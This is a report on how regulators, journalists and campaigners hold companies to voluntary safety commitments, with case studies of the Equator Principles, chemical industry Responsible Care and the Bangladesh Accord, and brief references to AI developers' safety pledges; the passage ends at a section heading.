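# How Regulators, Journalists and Campaigners Use Companies' Voluntary Safety Commitments as Yardsticks

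## How a voluntary promise becomes a yardstick

A voluntary commitment is a public promise about future conduct that no law required the company to make. Banks have promised to check the environmental harm of the projects they finance, chemical manufacturers to run their plants more safely, clothing brands to buy from safer factories, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to test their systems for dangerous abilities. Authorities usually cannot punish a company simply for breaking such a promise, but regulators, journalists, researchers and campaign groups still use it as a yardstick, quoting it and judging the company by it. When Google released its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards, critics quoted the safety commitments that Google had signed at a summit in Seoul the year before.

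### The steps

The sequence is much the same from one industry to the next. A company makes a promise. Someone outside the company then turns the promise into a pass-or-fail test of the company's conduct, a step called uptake in this report. The outsider checks what the company did against the test and announces the result. The company can then comply, dispute the outsider's reading, rewrite the promise, or ignore the charge and wait. Consequences such as lost customers, a new law or a lawsuit may follow, or nothing may happen.

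Using a promise as a yardstick can go wrong at any point. A promise to "take safety seriously" contains no test, so the outsider has to supply one, and the company can object to it. Comparing the company's conduct with the promise requires facts that the company usually holds. Outsiders also make mistakes. In 1995 the environmental group Greenpeace campaigned against Shell's plan to dispose of its Brent Spar oil installation in the North Sea, alleging that 5,000 tons of oil remained on board. The campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation before Greenpeace admitted that it had greatly overestimated the amount.

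That episode comes from Grant and Keohane's *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), which also gives a usefully strict definition of accountability. Under this definition, some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met their responsibilities under those standards, and impose sanctions if they have not. Both the standards and the judge's authority must be generally recognized as legitimate.

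A voluntary commitment meets perhaps half of this definition. The company endorsed the standard, so it can hardly call it illegitimate. But it never agreed that a newspaper or a campaign group may apply the standard, and the newspaper's only sanction is publicity. Outsiders also can't count on shareholders, who have formal power over the company but, as Grant and Keohane point out, little reason to object to behavior that benefits it at other people's expense. The outsiders' claim to judge therefore rests on the looser ground that the company's conduct affects them or the people they speak for.

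### Why the weaker party gains

A campaign group that wants a company to do something the company has never promised must first persuade people that this is the right standard, and the company can contest the point for years on grounds of cost, expertise or fairness. *Raising expectations* (Mertus, 2004) describes what it took to establish one standard from scratch, the international treaty on tobacco control. Formal talks opened in 2000. The coalition of campaign groups behind the treaty grew from eight members to more than 120 within three years, while the American delegation turned from an ally into an obstacle. After 171 nations agreed on a text in March 2003, the groups still had to press governments to ratify it.

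Once a company has made a promise, its critics no longer need to win the argument over what the standard should be. They only need to show that the company did not do what it said it would. The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink named this tactic accountability politics in their 1998 book *Activists Beyond Borders*. The term means holding powerful actors to policies or principles they have already endorsed.

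The tactic overlaps with the better-known "naming, blaming and shaming", which Mertus defines as naming a violation, publicly identifying the violator (traditionally a state, increasingly a corporation) and using a public campaign to shame it into compliance. Shaming can appeal to any norm the audience holds. The 2004 draft of Grant and Keohane's article gives the example of Nike, which activists attacked in the late 1990s for hiring contractors that used sweatshop labor. Nike had not necessarily broken any law, but the activists objected that the arrangement was unjust. Accountability politics adds a charge of inconsistency, which people can follow even if they have no opinion about factory wages or AI risk.

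*The Community Trap*, a 2001 study by the political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig, examines what being held to a promise can do to the target. It asks why the European Union agreed to take in countries from Central and Eastern Europe when its members' interests alone suggested it should not. Of the twelve member states of the early 1990s, only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted an early and firm commitment to enlargement. The applicants had almost no leverage, since the Union accounted for roughly 40 to 65 percent of most of these countries' trade, while they accounted for no more than about 5 percent, on average, of its members' external trade. Yet in March 1998 the Union opened the accession process with ten of them.

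Schimmelfennig argues that the Community had justified itself from the beginning as a union for all of Europe's liberal democracies. The applicants and their supporters kept pointing to the gap between that rhetoric and a policy of keeping the East at a distance. Reluctant governments could not openly oppose enlargement without damaging their own credibility as members, so they stopped opposing it, though they had not changed their minds. Schimmelfennig calls this rhetorical entrapment, and the idea also applies to any speaker who made a promise for show and finds that openly abandoning it would do them more harm than keeping it.

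Schimmelfennig concedes that the main sign of entrapment is the absence of objections, and that there is no direct evidence of what the silent governments were thinking. The mechanism also depends on the target caring about its standing with the people who quote its words. EU governments had to go on dealing with one another as members of the same community, whereas a company may care much less about a campaign group's opinion.

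The third idea, decoupling, is older. It is the gap between what an organization says it does and what it actually does. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations often adopt formal policies because outsiders expect them to, then keep their daily work separate from those policies.

A hypothetical case shows how decoupling, accountability politics and entrapment differ. An AI company promises outside audits of its models but never commissions any. This is decoupling, and it can last for years if nobody checks. A newspaper then prints the promise and asks to see the audits, which is accountability politics. If the company decides that publicly dropping the promise would do it more harm than paying for the audits, and so pays for them, it is entrapped. If it can ignore the story without harm, there is accountability politics without entrapment, and the decoupling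 continues.

### Do people really judge by the promise?

All of this assumes that an audience judges conduct more harshly when it breaks a promise. The best test comes from climate policy. *International commitments and domestic opinion* (Tingley and Tomz, 2020) reports three survey experiments on American adults about the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate pact under which each country sets its own emissions target and faces no penalty for missing it.

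In the main experiment, 2,230 people read about a hypothetical future. Some read that the US government had joined the agreement in 2021 and pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25 percent within ten years, and the others read that it had refused to join and made no pledge. Everyone then chose between pairs of policies drawn from three options: cutting emissions by 25 percent and raising household energy costs by $32 a month, cutting them by 10 percent for $10 a month, or doing nothing. A further experiment with 1,248 people changed the size of the pledge to 10 or 30 percent. The percentages preferring the more ambitious policy in each pair were as follows.

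| Choice | No pledge | Pledged 10% | Pledged 25% | Pledged 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut 25% rather than do nothing | 64 | 76 | 78 | 69 |
| Cut 25% rather than 10% | 36 | 28 | 65 | 57 |
| Cut 10% rather than do nothing | 74 | 84 | 75 | 71 |

The most important result is in the middle row, where support for the larger, more expensive cut rose from barely a third of respondents without a pledge to nearly two thirds with a pledge of exactly that size. The effect held across parties. Among Republicans, support for a 25 percent cut over inaction rose from 46 to 66 percent. Price did not remove the effect either. In the remaining experiment, with 1,574 people, the larger cut cost $16, $64 or $128 a month, and at $64 the pledge raised support for it over the smaller cut from 27 to 63 percent. Half the respondents had also read that the agreement carried no legal or economic penalties, but this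 made no difference to their answers.

Tingley and Tomz conclude that a pledge becomes a reference point, so people judge a policy by its distance from the target as well as by their own preferences. A target can therefore be too low or too high to build the most support. A 10 percent pledge made a 10 percent cut look like a duty fulfilled, and support for doing more fell below the level with no pledge. Support for a 25 percent cut was higher with a 30 percent pledge than with no pledge, but lower than with a 25 percent pledge. Under the 30 percent pledge, a 25 percent cut broke the promise just as inaction did, so people distinguished less between the two.

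The experiments used governments' pledges and imaginary scenarios, so the numbers do not transfer to companies. Respondents who read about a pledge also read, beside each policy, whether it would "honor" or "violate" that pledge. The experiments therefore measure the effect of a promise combined with someone pointing out the breach, which is normally an outsider's job. That combination describes uptake well, but it is also a reason to doubt that promises do much when nobody points out a breach.

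The results suggest that companies may be tempted to make modest promises, which are easy to keep and may also persuade the public that modest conduct is enough.

### Vagueness works both ways

Companies can also make a promise easier to keep by wording it vaguely. An AI developer can more easily keep the promise "we will test our models" than "we will publish test results on release day".

Almost any developer could sign a broad promise to test its models. Because the promise covers kinds of model and danger that nobody had thought of when the company signed it, critics can still invoke it years later. But its breadth also makes it easier for the company to defend itself, since the promise doesn't specify which tests to run, who should run them, how thorough they should be, or whether they should happen before or after release. A company that ran a single internal check can say that it kept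 its word, and outsiders who never saw the check cannot easily prove otherwise.

Anyone can check the second promise. If release day passes and no results appear, the company has broken it, and only small questions remain in dispute, such as what counts as a release. But the promise covers much less, and fewer companies will sign it. It does not require the tests to be good, and it does not apply to a model that the company uses internally and never releases.

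Schimmelfennig lists the ways in which targets of shaming try to evade a standard: they play it down, reinterpret it to their advantage, question whether it applies to the case at hand, or bring up a competing value that favors them. All of these are harder when the standard is clear and consistent. A speaker who uses one argument this year and its opposite the next also loses credibility.

Climate pledges offer a way to check the suspicion that vague promises are inflated, promising a lot while leaving a way out. Tørstad and Wiborg (2023), in *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges*, note that the Paris Agreement set few rules for what a pledge had to contain. This helped bring in nearly every country but left many pledges close to unverifiable. In the first round, 32 pledges contained an absolute emissions target, 78 promised reductions against a business-as-usual forecast,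 9 set a target for emissions intensity, and 35 only outlined policies and actions.

Their model splits the ambiguity of a pledge into structural uncertainty, which is what a government cannot know about its own capacity to deliver, and strategic ambiguity, which is deliberate obfuscation. They argue that a government promises less when it is unsure what it can deliver and expects criticism if it fails. If vague pledges were more ambitious than precise ones, the likely explanation would be that governments were inflating their promises; if they were less ambitious, it would be caution. Across all the pledges under the agreement, the vague ones were less ambitious, measured by the global temperature rise each pledge implied. The pattern was stronger in democracies, where voters, courts and campaigners can punish a government for breaking a pledge. In a survey experiment in five democracies,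 the likelihood that countries would comply with a climate agreement affected public support more than the agreement's ambition did.

This is a correlation among states, so some individual pledges may still be vague on purpose. But it weakens the assumption that a vaguely worded promise will always be broken. An AI company may not know which tests will be possible two years from now, or its lawyers may have wanted a way out, and the wording can look the same to outsiders in both cases. Pressing for more precise wording may then produce a smaller promise. Tørstad and Wiborg expect that some governments with ambiguous targets would pledge more if the ambiguity fell, but in their model governments are cautious because they lack information, which redrafting alone cannot supply.

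### Three routes to a consequence

A yardstick has force only if falling short of it has consequences. These can include damage to a company's reputation, new legislation or court action, and the prospect of any of them may change the company's conduct before anyone acts.

Reputation is the quickest and least predictable route. Grant and Keohane list seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics, several of which work largely through reputation. Investors and consumers withdraw their money, peer organizations stop cooperating, or the public thinks worse of the offender. Firms with brand names to protect are the most exposed. In their 2004 draft, they add that reputational pressure is hard to apply without firm agreement on what counts as legitimate behavior, and that an actor with ample resources and loyal support at home may be largely immune to it. A public promise helps with the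 first problem because the company has already agreed to something, but it does nothing about the second.

Legislation works more slowly. Lawmakers can codify voluntary promises by making the promised conduct a legal duty or by requiring companies to keep whatever promises they publish. An existing promise weakens a company's usual objection that a rule would be unworkable, because the company has already said publicly that it does what the rule would require. But the company can also present the promise as proof that no law is needed.

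Courts consider whether the defendant broke the law, which is a narrower question than campaigners ask. Breaking a promise to the public is often not illegal in itself, so whoever sues has to find a legal rule that the breach violates. The most likely is the rule against misleading people. Someone bringing this kind of suit, called a deception claim, argues that the company said it had safeguards, people believed it, and the safeguards were missing. The wording of the promise matters again here, because a specific statement is far easier to prove false than a general one.

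## The Equator Principles and the campaigners who watched the banks

The Equator Principles are a voluntary standard under which banks assess the environmental and social risks of the dams, mines, pipelines and power plants they finance. No court or regulator enforces them, so a bank that ignores them mainly risks its reputation. Campaigners began citing the standard to criticize banks soon after its launch in 2003, and the record is now long enough to compare the banks' commitments with their lending.

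### What the banks signed

Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, trace the Equator Principles to campaigns against ABN AMRO, Barclays, Citigroup and WestLB. The Rainforest Action Network, for example, attacked Citigroup over fossil-fuel and logging projects, and Friends of the Earth attacked Dutch banks over palm oil production in Indonesia. In 2002 a coalition of campaign groups drafted the Collevecchio Declaration, a list of demands on the financial sector. The four banks and six others responded with the Equator Principles. In 2004 the groups behind the declaration founded BankTrack, a network that monitors what banks finance.

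The banks based their environmental rules on the policies of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that finances private companies, as Wright (2011) notes in *Global Banks, the Environment, and Human Rights*. According to *The Equator Principles* (2005), the ten founding banks accounted for about 30 percent of the world market in syndicated project loans and promised to apply the standard to every project costing more than $50 million.

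The promise covered project finance, in which the project's own income repays the loan. A protest that stops a dam or a mine can therefore cost the bank its money, which gave campaigners unusual leverage.

The original wording of the Equator Principles appears in the *Equator Principles Compliance Complaint*, which the Argentine Center for Human Rights and Environment (CEDHA) sent to the Dutch bank ING in December 2005. Under the Principles, a bank sorts each project by risk. For projects in the two riskier categories, A and B, the borrower must complete an environmental assessment that covers matters such as pollution, the combined effects of neighboring projects, and less harmful alternatives. Category A projects also need a plan to limit and monitor the damage, consultation with the people affected, and review by an independent expert. A bank that adopts the Principles promises not to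 lend directly to a project whose borrower will not or cannot comply.

At the decisive points, however, the text relied on the bank's own opinion. The assessment had to address the key issues "to our satisfaction", and the test for consultation was whether "we are satisfied" with it, so a bank accused of a breach could always answer that it had been satisfied. Each bank also sorted projects by its internal guidelines, and no outside body checked the results.

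### A pulp mill on the Uruguay River

CEDHA's complaint concerned a pulp mill that the Finnish company Botnia planned at Fray Bentos in Uruguay, on the river that forms the border with Argentina. ING was arranging a $480 million loan package for the mill. The Argentine town of Gualeguaychú, across the river, depended largely on tourism.

CEDHA quoted the first five Principles and listed what it considered the breaches of each. It could draw its facts from the IFC's independent ombudsman rather than from ING. The IFC was also considering the project, and the ombudsman had already taken up a complaint that CEDHA had brought for nearly 40,000 people. In a preliminary report, the ombudsman found that the environmental assessments had not properly identified the people affected, had not considered the combined effects of Botnia's mill and a second one planned nearby, and had been based on inadequate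 consultation. Because the banks had borrowed the IFC's rules, CEDHA could present these findings as evidence that financing the mill would break ING's promise. It asked ING to suspend any financing, investigate, and explain its position in public.

According to CEDHA's *Request for Response to Equator Principles Compliance Complaint* (2006), ING named the Principles among the conditions for its participation and said it would review a new IFC study of the two mills' combined effects. Three months after the complaint, the bank had still not answered the individual allegations. CEDHA threatened to file another complaint, this time under the guidelines for multinational companies issued by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. CEDHA, BankTrack and Friends of the Earth also told ING that they would raise the mill at the bank's shareholders' meeting on April 25, 2006.

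On April 12 the bank announced that it was pulling out of the project. ING (2006) called this a joint decision with the project's sponsor and said it was "not based on the assessment of the project's compliance with Equator Principles". CEDHA thanked the bank anyway. CEDHA's *Response to ING's Pullout of Uruguay Papermill Project by Botnia* (2006) also pointed out that the Principles had no rules or independent body for handling complaints, so the group had to invent the procedure it was using.

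It is hard to say how much the complaint contributed. The timing, two weeks before the shareholders' meeting, suggests that publicity mattered. But protesters were also blocking the bridges between the two countries, both governments were talking of going to the International Court of Justice, and the IFC had postponed its own decision. Any of these could have deterred a lender. ING's denial is not conclusive, since a bank that admitted to withdrawing over the Principles would have invited more complaints.

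The mill went ahead with Nordea, a Nordic bank, replacing ING, as BankTrack's *ING withdraws finance for Botnia paper mill in Uruguay* (2006) recounts, and CEDHA filed its OECD complaint against Nordea instead. The Swedish office that handled the case found nothing to support the allegations, according to OECD's *Financing of a pulp mill project in Uruguay*. In November 2006 the boards of the IFC and its sister agency for investment guarantees approved a $170 million investment and a guarantee of up to $350 million. IFC (2006) said it was convinced that the mill would cause no environmental harm, which was awkward for the campaigners, who had built their case on the findings of the IFC's ombudsman. The appeal to ING's promise may have led the bank to withdraw, but the study of combined effects, which was a real gain, came from the complaint to the ombudsman, who had a formal procedure and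 the power to audit.

### How talk might commit a bank

Haack and colleagues looked for a slower effect. Between 2009 and 2011 they interviewed 34 people, including campaigners, consultants and staff of banks that had and had not adopted the Principles. They interviewed eight of the 34 twice. They also collected more than 750 public documents from 2003 to 2010 and marked 3,921 story elements in them. From this material they identified three competing narratives.

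Banks mostly described the Principles as a success. In their account, the Principles spread quickly because they made business sense, and the remaining task was to persuade other banks, especially in China and India, to join.

According to the failure narrative, the Principles spread because they were easy to sign, since a bank could join just by issuing a press release, and they changed little. Only campaigners made this argument in the documents, though some bank employees made it in interviews. Interviewees described ways around the Principles. A bank could invent a risk category such as B+ to keep a project out of category A, or restructure the financing as an ordinary corporate loan, which the Principles did not cover. One banker had met a bank that had adopted the Principles and was surprised to learn it needed to train its project finance staff about the environment.

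The third narrative, commitment, came from the banks. They took up the campaigners' theme that signatories must do what they had signed up to, describing new policies and promising more. In interviews, people also compared the Principles to a Trojan horse, because a bank that adopted them had to hire specialists to apply them, and the specialists then pushed for change elsewhere in the bank.

From 2003 to 2006 the banks talked mainly about how widely the Equator Principles had spread, and from 2007 to 2010 they talked increasingly about how they were carrying them out. Meanwhile, the share of general and trade press coverage that judged the Principles negatively fell from 65 percent in 2004 to 31 percent in 2010.

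Haack and colleagues call the process behind this shift moral entrapment and creeping commitment. When critics point out that a bank is not doing what it signed up to do, the bank promises to do better, which indirectly admits the gap. Its employees then have a public statement to live up to, and some have jobs that depend on it. They push for the critics' demands inside the bank, partly out of conviction and partly to gain influence, and practice slowly moves toward the promise. On this view, decoupling, the gap between words and practice, is temporary. Some banks that had stayed out seem to have feared this process, telling the researchers that the Principles "may get out of control".

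The study acknowledges that its data cannot show that criticism caused the banks' new way of talking, and that it has no direct evidence that any particular bank changed its conduct. The Trojan horse story, which is central to its argument, appeared only twice in the documents. A bank that meant to do nothing could also make a new promise about the future whenever critics exposed the last one, and its documents would show the same shift in language. One campaigner said that banks did come round to the groups' demands after some years, but with something "very much watered down".

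Haack and colleagues conclude that low entry requirements may be an advantage, because they attract many banks that scrutiny can then influence, and that tolerating some hypocrisy along the way may be worthwhile. But the mechanism they describe depends on public criticism, so it would stop working if campaigners became too tolerant.

### Did lending change?

Loan contracts are a better test than public statements. Four of the largest US banks adopted the Principles at different times: Citi in June 2003, Bank of America in April 2004, Wells Fargo in July 2005 and JPMorgan in December 2006. *The Economic Consequences of Firms' Commitment to ESG Practices*, by Amiram, Gavious and colleagues, uses these dates to compare how each bank's corporate loans changed after adoption with how loans changed at banks that had not yet adopted or never did. The sample covers loans made from 2001 to 2007.

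After adoption, the four banks' contracts contained more environmental covenants, which are conditions that the borrower must meet or risk default. These required borrowers to report environmental problems, commission audits or clean up pollution. Loans with such covenants were more likely to end early or be renegotiated, which suggests that the banks enforced them. Borrowers paid a smaller interest margin, and their environmental performance improved. The margin also fell for companies that borrowed from the same bank before and after it adopted the principles, which suggests that the fall was not only due to cleaner companies moving to these banks.

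The Principles did not then cover these commercial loans, so the finding fits the claim that the effects of adoption spread beyond the Principles' formal scope. It fits the proposed sequence less well, because the contracts had already changed while, by Haack and colleagues' account, banks were still mostly advertising how many of them had signed. Perhaps adoption itself brought the trained staff and standard clauses, and years of public argument mattered less.

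Attaching stricter conditions to a loan is also different from refusing it. In *Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks' Climate Commitments*, Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) examined 59 banking groups that made nearly 40 percent of the world's syndicated loans (loans shared by several banks) between 2015 and 2022. On average, the banks cut the share of this lending that went to high-emission industries, but those that had signed climate commitments did not cut it reliably more than the others. The main tests cover three other voluntary initiatives, and the Equator Principles are used only in a check on the results. The method also could not detect a bank moving its lending from a dirtier to a cleaner company within the same industry.

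The two studies are compatible. The Principles only required a bank to attach tougher terms to a coal plant's loan, so a bank could comply and still finance the plant. Neither study measured what happened to rivers or villages near the projects, which was the campaigners' original concern. One campaign group quoted by Haack and colleagues complained that nobody knew whether a bank's decisions to finance 20 projects and turn down 66 had improved anything on the ground.

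### Dakota Access and the fourth version

Thirteen Equator banks joined a loan of up to $2.5 billion for the Dakota Access Pipeline and a connected pipeline in the United States. The Standing Rock Sioux tribe opposed Dakota Access as a threat to its water and sacred land. The BankTrack network and its allies asked the banks' coordinating body, in *An open letter to the Equator Principles Association* (2016), to press these members to stop paying out the loan. They also complained that the Principles had taken more than a decade to mention climate, and that the third version, from 2014, placed almost no meaningful climate conditions on borrowers.

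The association's chair replied a month later in *Equator Principles Financial Institutions' (EPFIs) Climate Commitments* (2016), writing that the association could not comment on individual projects and was "not a standard setter". Campaigners who went to the association about a project would therefore be sent back to the individual banks, each of which had promised only to satisfy itself that its projects met the principles.

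Pressure from inside the membership achieved more. BankTrack's *Ten Equator banks demand decisive action on Indigenous peoples following DAPL debacle* reports that ten member banks, five of them lenders to the Dakota Access Pipeline, demanded action on Indigenous peoples' rights in 2017. The loan's lead banks, including Citi, did not join them. According to the *Joint Letter to EPFIs to Protect Indigenous Peoples*, many lenders found that their contracts kept them in the project even if they wanted to leave, so banks needed to apply the Principles before signing.

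The dispute led to a rewrite of the standard, but critics, including the University of Colorado Boulder in *New Equator Principles Draft Falls Short of Adequately Assessing Social Risk* (2019), thought the 2019 draft still failed Indigenous peoples. The fourth version has applied to new transactions since October 2020. It covers project finance from $10 million. It also covers large corporate loans tied to a particular project, which narrows one of the loopholes that Haack and colleagues' interviewees described.

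The two sides still disagreed about what the Principles were for. In its *Open Response to BankTrack and Colleagues* (2021), the Equator Principles Association insisted that they had always been a framework for managing risk, while campaigners read them as a promise to the people living near the projects. In April 2023 BankTrack turned to a different standard, complaining to a United Nations working group that the association was failing its responsibilities under the UN's principles on business and human rights.

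### Four banks leave

In March 2024 the association's website showed that JPMorgan, Citi, Wells Fargo and Bank of America, the four banks whose contracts Amiram and colleagues had studied, were no longer members. *JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BoA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles* (Jessop, Binnie and Kerber, 2024) reports their explanations. Citi and Wells Fargo cited a restructuring of the association, JPMorgan said its in-house experts made membership unnecessary, and Bank of America stressed its ability to make independent decisions. Devex's *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group* confirms that the association had changed its governance and its rules for signatories. Republican politicians had also been suggesting that joint environmental initiatives might break antitrust law.

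Campaigners also cited the banks' earlier commitment when they criticised the exit from the Equator Principles. Sierra Club's *Big 4 US Banks Abandon Standards to Protect Environment and Communities* (2024) noted that Citi used to boast of being a "founding signatory". But all four banks said that the Principles would continue to inform their work, and Wells Fargo said it would consider them "where we deem appropriate". It is hard for campaigners to show that a bank has broken a promise this vague.

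Entrapment holds a company only while leaving would hurt it more than staying, and the four banks now faced a second audience that objected to membership itself. Their later departures from another climate group give the political explanation some support. By January 2025 all four had left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, and Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Quits Climate Finance Group, Following Citi, BofA* (2025) notes that departures from the alliance were concentrated in the United States. Barclays, HSBC and Deutsche Bank were still Equator members after the four left, and ING (2025) still stated that it would not provide project loans to clients unable or unwilling to comply with the Principles.

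JPMorgan's explanation is what creeping commitment would predict from a bank that had absorbed the standard so fully that it no longer needed the pledge, but a bank that wanted to be free of the pledge would say the same thing. Researchers could help to distinguish the two possibilities by comparing the environmental conditions in the four banks' loans before and after March 2024 with those in loans from banks that stayed.

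## Two industrial safety pledges after disasters: Responsible Care and the Bangladesh Accord

Unlike the Equator banks, which made their promises under pressure from campaigners, chemical companies and clothing brands made theirs after mass deaths. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and in April 2013 the collapse of Rana Plaza, a complex of garment factories in Bangladesh, killed more than 1,100. The chemical industry responded with a code of conduct called Responsible Care, which its trade association supervised. The clothing brands signed the Bangladesh Accord, a contract with trade unions.

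### A code without an inspector

Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites industry polls showing that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. A careless company's accidents therefore hurt careful companies too, and no company could repair the industry's reputation alone. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

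Responsible Care had ten guiding principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices covering plant safety, pollution, transport, employees' health, dealings with suppliers and customers, and relations with neighbors. The codes specified what companies had to organize, but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how large the reduction should be. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

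Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association, with no outside check required. The association's stated policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had expelled nobody over the code by the time King and Lenox wrote. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of expulsions was partly due to antitrust law, which restricts how far competitors may punish one another.

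Scholars disagreed about whether such a program could work. Some expected embarrassment to take the place of penalties, since the chief executive of a lagging company would have to face others at the association's meetings. They also thought members would learn from one another and come to share new values. Others expected companies to join for the good name and then do little, a danger King and Lenox describe as a smoke screen. If every company displays the same code, outsiders can't tell the good ones from the bad, and after an accident a bad one can say it followed accepted practice.

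### Measuring the members

To find out which side was right, King and Lenox needed evidence from outside the association, which the US government had. Since 1987, federal rules have required manufacturing plants above a certain size to report how much they release of each of more than 200 toxic chemicals. These reports began before Responsible Care and covered both members and non-members.

The two researchers followed 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, using the government's thresholds for reporting accidental spills, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each narrow branch of the industry in each year, they estimated the expected emissions of a plant of a given size. A plant's score was the standardized gap between its actual and expected emissions, and a company's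 score was the average for its plants, weighted by size. A company therefore did not score badly merely because it was large or made a product that is dirty to produce.

Members of Responsible Care were larger, better known and more specialized in chemicals than other companies. They were also dirtier, both because they worked in dirtier branches of the industry and because they emitted more than similar companies in the same branch. This fits the view that companies joined to hide poor performance, but a dirty company might also join because it needs help.

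From 1990 to 1996 members improved their scores more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year. This was a small difference on a scale where the standard deviation among companies was 0.8. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, although that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They were therefore more confident that the program did no good than that it did harm.

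A comparison with the years before the program supports the same conclusion. After 1990, the annual rate at which non-members cut emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rate rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped non-members more, by turning public attention on them. The whole industry's emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. A member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction under Responsible Care, and only the comparison with non-members would have shown that the code probably did not cause it.

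The study's models explained only a few percent of the variation in companies' improvement. If members reported their emissions more carefully than others in 1990, they would have looked dirtier than they were, and they might have progressed more slowly because they had fewer easy improvements to make. Emissions are also a poor measure of how well a company prevents accidents, which was the concern Bhopal had raised.

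Another problem is that companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with a larger sample of 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They used instrumental variables, a method that relies on factors that influence whether a company joins but do not otherwise affect its pollution. Their result was also unfavorable to the program, as they found that membership made pollution worse.

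### The industry lets in outside checkers

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties, and that "informed outsiders" should administer them. Their model was the nuclear power industry, whose self-regulatory body was backed by a federal regulator. That body had twice shown the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

Responsible Care had changed by 2002, when Lenox was presenting further research. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a representative of the program said the criticism was out of date because a modern management system had replaced the old codes and members now had to run a security program with third-party verification. He also cited the program's formal recognition at that year's United Nations summit in Johannesburg. King later gave the research some of the credit for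 the changes. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal government report according to which the study had a direct role in improving the program.

In this case, outsiders used a company pledge as a yardstick and got it strengthened, but this took more than a decade and depended on data that the pledge did not provide. The two studies do not show whether outside verification reduced pollution, because their data end in 1996 and 2001. The reform also did not settle what Responsible Care required in other countries. *Voluntary Codes*, which examines the Canadian program, notes that chemical associations in many countries did not make the code a condition of membership.

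### A contract signed in three weeks

Clothing brands also had voluntary codes. Before 2013, each brand typically sent auditors to check its own suppliers in Bangladesh, where the government had fewer than 100 labor inspectors for more than 24,000 factories. Those audits did not prevent a fire at the Tazreen factory that killed 112 workers less than six months before the Rana Plaza building collapsed.

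After the collapse, unions and labor groups used the public outcry to press the brands for a stronger commitment. Within three weeks they had negotiated the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which took effect on May 15, 2013. Signing was voluntary, but brands that signed accepted binding arbitration of disputes, and the unions could enforce awards in the courts of a brand's home country. More than 200 companies eventually joined, covering over 1,600 factories. Brands and unions had equal votes on the steering committee, with a non-voting chair from the International Labour Organization, the UN's labor agency. Four campaign groups attended without a vote.

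Reinecke and Donaghey's *From Constructive Ambiguity to Escalating Commitment* (2025) is the fullest account of what followed. Over eight years, they conducted 143 interviews, made six trips to Bangladesh and read the steering committee's minutes.

The Accord's negotiators deliberately left the most contentious terms vague. Brands had to "require" their suppliers to take part in inspections and repairs, and had to help make the repairs financially feasible, but the text did not say who would pay. One brand's representative called the wording "a bit of a fudge". So many companies would probably not have signed so quickly if the terms had been clearer, but the vagueness also made the commitments easier to evade.

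Some brands soon avoided paying for repairs. Engineers found safety hazards in every factory they inspected, and the International Labour Organization estimated that repairs would cost about $403 million in total, and between $120,000 and $320,000 at most factories. Almost two years after the signing, the average factory had completed only 22 percent of its repairs, and nine months later it had completed 31 percent. Several brands often bought from the same factory, and the Accord did not say how they should divide the responsibility. A member of the Accord's staff described three brands refusing to pay a $500,000 bill while other customers of the same factory paid nothing.

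### How the unions made the brands settle the details

The steering committee filled the gaps with its own rules. The most important one gave every shared factory a lead brand, which had the main responsibility for making sure that the repairs happened and that the factory could finance them. Some thought this went beyond what the brands had signed. The committee also set up joint financing meetings, where the Accord's staff could examine and approve a factory's plan to pay for repairs.

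New rules alone did not make brands act, and the unions and campaign groups used different kinds of pressure. The Accord published its list of factories with inspection and repair reports, so anyone could see who was behind. In mid-2015 the Clean Clothes Campaign and the Worker Rights Consortium used these reports to show that almost 90 percent of H&M's 229 suppliers in the program were far behind schedule. H&M was not the worst performer, but the groups chose it because it was the most visible buyer and they hoped the exposure would frighten the other brands.

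The unions instead pursued brands with poor records. From late 2015 they compiled each company's repair rates, and they wrote to about 40 of the weakest, telling each that they had reason to believe it was in breach and asking for a meeting. They then sent between 20 and 25 companies letters saying they intended to file charges. They filed charges against six and took two to arbitration.

Most brands moved well before that point. Some opened offices in Bangladesh and hired engineers, and some tied staff bonuses to the rate of repairs. Sourcing directors, who decide where orders go, began raising safety with factory owners, who listened to them more than to ethics staff. Leading brands also began holding the others to the agreement, because an unsafe factory anywhere in the program could damage them all. The steering committee's company members enlisted the ten largest signatories to press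 the worst performers. One brand told a campaigner that the enforcement letters were the most useful thing the unions ever did for the Accord. Factories had completed 85 percent of the repairs when the first agreement ended in 2018, and more than 93 percent by early 2021.

### Two arbitrations and no ruling

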